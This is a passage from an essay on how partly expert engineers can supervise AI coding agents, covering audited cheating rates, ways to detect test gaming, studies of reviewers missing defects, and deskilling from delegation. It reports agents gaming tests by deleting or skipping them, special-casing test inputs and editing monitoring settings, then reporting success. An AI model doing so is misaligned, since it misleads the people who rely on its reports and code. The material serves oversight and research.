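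Choosing between the other two is harder, because she also has to consider how good their honest work is. If 98.5% of Claude Fable 5.2's honest locks were sound, it would match GPT-6.2 Astra despite cheating more often. This is plausible, since Hong gave Claude Fable 5.2 much better grades on Epoch's real work. Goldman's rule about trusting the less biased expert applies only when the novice has no other evidence, and here she has Hong's grades.

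The rates are much less useful for deciding whether to accept the locking scheme. Even an agent that never cheated would produce sound locks only 95% of the time in this example, and she needs 98% confidence to skip the specialist's review. An average over 25 scenarios may also hide large differences between them. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. It would almost certainly cheat on her job if the job resembled that one scenario, but otherwise might not cheat at all.

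Measured rates of cheating can also vary widely between audits of the same type of test. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records from a well-known set of hacking challenges. When he tested agents without telling them not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so about 15% of all attempts passed by cheating. That is about 50 times NIST's rate. The two audits used different models and methods, and NIST had warned that its figures included only the cheating its current tool had detected. A supervisor who saw only one of these numbers could not tell how much it depended on the audit.

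A non-expert gets her evidence about an agent's dispositions through experts. She can look up who owns the company that built the agent, but not what its training rewarded. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which protects the results but prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular act should have counted as cheating. Levy would say that she is extending her trust in Gray Swan to the agents it ranks, and he would be right about the exact percentages.

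Goldman's worry about a bias that runs through a whole field also applies to coding agents. Developers everywhere train agents on tasks that a program can score. If this teaches every agent to neglect anything that no test measures, such as a server crash that happens once a year, ranking the agents won't reveal the neglect. An AI judge from the same industry might overlook it too.

### Using known incentives to direct a search

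An engineer doesn't need an exact cheating rate to benefit from knowing what training rewards. If an agent's training rewarded passing visible checks, she should look where the code could pass a check without doing its job. She can do much of this without understanding locks:

- She can list the files the agent changed. A job about simultaneous retries gives it no obvious reason to touch the alert settings or old tests.
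- She can search the new code for test order numbers, or for any condition that makes it behave differently on the test server.
- She can count the tests before and after the change, in case the agent has deleted some or told the test program to skip them.
- She can run a few cases that the agent has never seen, such as the $50 refund.

Any of these signs could have an innocent explanation. For example, the agent may have changed an old test because it contained a mistake. But the signs give her a specific question to ask, and a colleague can help her check the answer.

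She can also make cheating harder. When Thaman closed off simple shortcuts in the test environment, the cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. For the payments service, she might similarly deny the agent permission to edit the monitoring settings or the bank's simulated replies.

Incentives also affect how much she should believe particular statements. If an agent that tends to report success says the lock failed in three of 1,000 runs, that is informative, just as a drug company's unfavourable report about its own drug deserves attention. "All tests pass" is less informative, because she would expect to read it whether the agent had fixed the bug or gamed the tests.

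This search works best against gaming, because gaming often leaves traces in places that have little to do with the difficult part of the job. An honest mistake may leave none. If the agent didn't allow for the bank taking thirty-one seconds to answer, it will still have left the alerts on, kept every test and written nothing suspicious. The engineer will find the fault only if she or someone else thinks to try a slow reply.

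## How much skill a supervisor needs

The payments engineer would probably think to test a slow reply, because she has dealt with the bank for years. Unlike the philosophers' novice, people who supervise coding agents usually have some of the knowledge needed to judge the work, though how much it helps depends on what they know.

### Judging a craft without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) that people can know a field well without being able to do its work. They call one form of this knowledge interactional expertise. According to *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, people acquire it by talking with experts until they are fluent, without taking part in the practical work. Collins told Physics World there would be no science without it, since managers and peer reviewers have to make decisions in areas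 where they have no training.

To test the idea, Collins and his colleagues had a judge put open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone with only interactional expertise, without telling the judge which was which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes their best-known experiment, in which judges couldn't tell colour-blind people from people who see colours normally. The colour-blind people had heard others talk about colour all their lives.

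A supervisor can talk fluently about a specialty and still miss problems in the work, just as a colour-blind electrician can discuss red and green wires and still connect them the wrong way round. An engineer who has sat through years of design meetings may talk well about locks but overlook an expiry time in the code. She will, however, have learned what specialists ask. If she has heard several of them ask what happens when a server dies halfway through, she can ask the agent the same question and then try it on a test server.

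Collins and Evans also describe several kinds of meta-expertise, the skill of choosing between experts. An art critic who has never painted may have one kind, technical connoisseurship. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) give the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without having laid any. Another kind is downward discrimination, in which a specialist judges someone who knows less. A senior engineer uses it when she reviews a junior colleague's code, but she can't use it to judge an agent that knows more about locks than she does.

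A supervisor may be able to apply some judgment from another field, as a physicist does when running a telescope project. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, and *Expertise revisited II* distinguishes its technical side from "referred discrimination". An engineer who once worked on airline bookings may know nothing about the agent's locking scheme, but she has seen two passengers buy the same seat and will expect trouble when two requests arrive at the same time.

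A reviewer in American Scientist objects that the scheme makes sense when one specialty clearly matters to a problem, but works less well when several compete. The double-charging bug belongs mostly to one specialty, but the proposal to split up the payments service involves databases, security and the finance department's reporting. The engineer could know how to judge one of these and still not know which should take priority.

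### Recognising work better than one's own

The psychologist David Dunning is more pessimistic about people with partial knowledge. He is known for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which poor performers seem largely unaware of how poor they are. In his chapter *Dunning Kruger Effect*, he argues that gaps in people's knowledge lead them to make mistakes and also stop them from noticing those mistakes or seeing when someone else has chosen better. He calls the wider problem the "predicament of the flawed evaluator" and says that people often fail to recognise high competence in others.

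This seems to conflict with Nguyen's case of the academic adviser, whose better arguments were easy to recognise, but not every good answer is easy to recognise. Suppose the agent attaches a number to each lock so that the service can refuse a request that was delayed until after its lock expired. The supervisor may think the number is clutter and tell the agent to remove it. So a flawed evaluator can make good code worse, as well as let bad code through.

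### An experiment with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well programmers of different ability supervise a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect, and one had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied checks before they could move on, but the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

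The participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They saw their first-round results before starting the second, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Most of them did try to check the code. The 43 misses divide like this:

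| Where the checking stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as repeating the given example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In about two-thirds of the misses, nobody had tested anything specific to the task. In the second round, participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better. Practice at the tasks may explain some of this improvement.

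The share of silent defects people resolved rose with their Python skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people don't seem to learn to check an agent's work just by using agents a lot.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a supervisor's approval is worth. If a reviewer catches a share $c$ of defects and never objects to sound code, finding nothing wrong multiplies the odds that the code is sound by

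$\dfrac{1}{1 - c}$

Suppose the payments engineer is 95% confident in a change before anyone reviews it. Approval from a reviewer as good as the beginners would raise her confidence to 95.8%, and approval from one as good as the advanced programmers would raise it to 97.8%. Both are below the 98% she needs to skip the specialist.

The type of defect mattered at least as much as skill. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of 12 participants resolved this. In another, the agent had to merge overlapping class times, and its code also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 resolved this, yet average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. Anyone who has had a refund can guess that a charge and an equal refund should leave zero, whereas the other defect shows only when one class ends at exactly the minute the next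 begins. Similarly, the payments engineer would quickly notice a missing refund but might never test a reply that arrives just as a lock expires.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had resolved a silent defect than their confidence was, but only when compared with their own usual standard. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. Participants also spent longer on the silent defects they resolved (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). The engineer would therefore learn more from asking whether she had checked a change more carefully than usual, rather than whether she felt sure of it.

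The groups were small, with only six beginners and two silent defects each, so 16.7% means two defects out of 12. The researchers planted the faults, and real ones may be harder or easier to find. Each task was a single function that most of the participants could probably have written themselves, though at least one accepted code without understanding all of it. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about people whose agents far surpass them, but it would be surprising if such people did better on harder code.

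### How experienced developers supervise

Professional developers don't only read finished code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, most with at least seven years' programming experience, and found four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of files it must never delete.
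- *Co-planning* means agreeing on a design with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary. The developers rarely did this.
- *Post hoc review* means examining the result, and was the form they discussed most.

The first two suit a partial expert because they rely on things she already knows, such as how slowly the bank can reply.

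The developers used shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although several added that this depended on how good the tests were. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. The developers also tended to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works" about a feature he had released in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

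Deferring to the agent can be reasonable for someone who could only guess, but she should be less confident in the result than in code she could check. A developer who ships both kinds of code after the same quick look is treating them as equally safe.

The interviewers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small jobs. Their habits may have changed as agents became able to do a day's work or more.

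Experienced users worry about what they might miss. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the codebase, and 10 about security holes. Still, 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to consult them only at important milestones.

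Long experience seems to help most with faults that take a long time to show. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a programmer with over 20 years' experience sorted agents' mistakes by how soon a team would notice them. Spotting a misread requirement took attention but no special skill. Experience mattered most for spotting code that worked but would be hard to change later, such as a new component that duplicated one the project already had. Agents have improved a lot since March 2025, so the particular mistakes may be out of date, but a supervisor still can't tell how hard a program will be to maintain just by running it.

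Skilled people can also add something that agents lack. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 expert users on programming problems chosen because AI models almost always failed them, for example because the requirements were vague or partly in a diagram. The experts solved 31% of the problems with AI and 19% without it, while the models alone solved under 1%. The result shows that people can help where agents are weak, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

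### Whether delegation erodes the skill

If supervisors need to understand code, delegating the coding could gradually make them worse at supervision. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* separates two ways this could happen. In deskilling, an expert stops practising and gets worse, while in never-skilling, a novice never becomes good.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, looked at whether people understand code that an agent writes for them. They had 54 computer science students build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered unannounced questions about their code.

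Students who used the agent finished the website faster and more accurately than the others, but their average comprehension score was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. All the students then had to add features to their own websites with help only from the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, although they had started with better code. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

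Careful review seemed to recover some of the lost understanding. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next request. But the careful reviewers had also known more beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. With the agent, the less prepared students submitted code as accurate as the better prepared students' code, so a manager who saw only the websites couldn't have told which students understood their code.

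In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people learn new skills while an AI helps them. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two small features with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand, and the AI group hadn't worked significantly faster. Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out what is wrong with code and why. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

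The subject is close to the payments engineer's problem, because locks also control what happens when a program does several things at once. She might learn very little about locks by having an agent write them. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The assistant in the experiment was a chat window built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. An agent that fixes its own errors would leave her even fewer to fix.

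Losing skill would also weaken the case for dividing the work. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the engineer and the agent got 96 right together because she was better at the 20 about the company. If her accuracy on those fell to the agent's 60%, they would get 90 right, the same as the agent alone.

She might not notice the decline while she still had help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although the people who asked may have been weaker from the start.

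Junior developers may also lose some of the conversations that build interactional expertise. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that 12 of the 13 it interviewed no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax, libraries or implementation, because AI had already answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and architecture, and those conversations may be more useful to a future supervisor. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI. One made it a rule never to use a function without understanding the reason for it.

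### Evidence that AI can build skill

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised students' scores on a test taken without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI during the session added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. A gain also remained after the researchers excluded students who broke the test rules. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

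Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among their engineers. The four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and were the second-fastest group. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

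Larger studies also suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite competitions.

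So the engineer could delegate the lock and still learn from it by asking questions afterwards. She might ask why the lock needs an expiry time, predict what would happen without one, and then remove the expiry on a test server to see whether she was right. An hour of this wouldn't make her a specialist, but it could teach her which conditions to test next time. Doing the same for every change to the receipts page would make little sense.

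### Directing attention to the right place

Since most misses in *Looks Fine to Me* came from checking the wrong things, a supervisor might gain more from a hint about where to look than from another month of training. A visible failure seemed to act partly as such a hint. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make people less vigilant, though the second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

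A team could use this by occasionally slipping a known fault into the changes waiting for review and telling the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could also show which requirements no test has covered, though they haven't tried this. For the payments service, the engineer would know what to do next after reading "no test includes a bank reply slower than thirty seconds", but whoever writes that line still has to think of slow replies.

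Other aids try to change how people think about their own work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, reduced how much thinking they left to AI assistants. Thinking more for themselves should help supervisors who know what to look for, but it wouldn't supply a fact about locks that a supervisor has never learned.

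For difficult decisions, the woman who built the healthcare platform also sent the same brief to models from several companies, according to Ferris and Bonilla. The models answered without seeing each other's replies, and she then compared their reasons and the risks they listed. A risk that only one model listed would give her something specific to investigate, even if she couldn't tell which model was best at engineering.

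An agent can also learn when to consult a developer. Shukla and colleagues built an agent called Hedwig that adjusts how often it asks based on what the developer has approved and rejected before. In a test with a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four of the agent's 11 actions needed the developer's approval. Hedwig stopped to ask about all four and two others. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same preferences written into its instructions, stopped for only two of the four.

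An agent like this learns what its supervisor accepts, which may differ from what is safe. If the engineer approves ten locking changes because they look fine to her, it may learn to stop asking about locks. Hedwig also allows fixed rules that its learning can't override, so she could require it to pause before every change to the locking code.
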